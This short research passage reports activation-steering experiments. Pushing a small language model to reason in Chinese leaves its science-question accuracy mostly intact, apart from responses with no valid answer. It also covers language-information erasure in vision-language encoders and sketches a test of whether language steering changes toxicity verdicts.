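A model may use language information to choose its words but not to work out an answer. Srivastav tested this with 200 school science questions. Qwen 3.5-2B normally answered 92.0% correctly. Moderate steering made it reason in Chinese for 98% of the questions, and its accuracy fell to 80.5%. Most of the loss came from 26 responses without a valid final answer. Among the other 174, accuracy was 92.5%, so switching languages apparently did little harm to its reasoning. Stronger steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.

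The vision-language encoders gave a similar result, since erasing linearly readable language information hardly changed how well they matched images with text.

None of these experiments tested toxicity. Someone could test it by asking a frozen model whether each comment is toxic, pushing its vectors from English towards Spanish, and counting how many verdicts change compared with random pushes of the same size. The model should answer with a digit, so that a switch from "yes" to "sí" doesn't count as a new verdict. The direction should come from parallel sentences, so that it doesn't reflect differences in topic. Unchanged verdicts would be informative only if the same push, at the same layer, does switch the language when the model writes freely.
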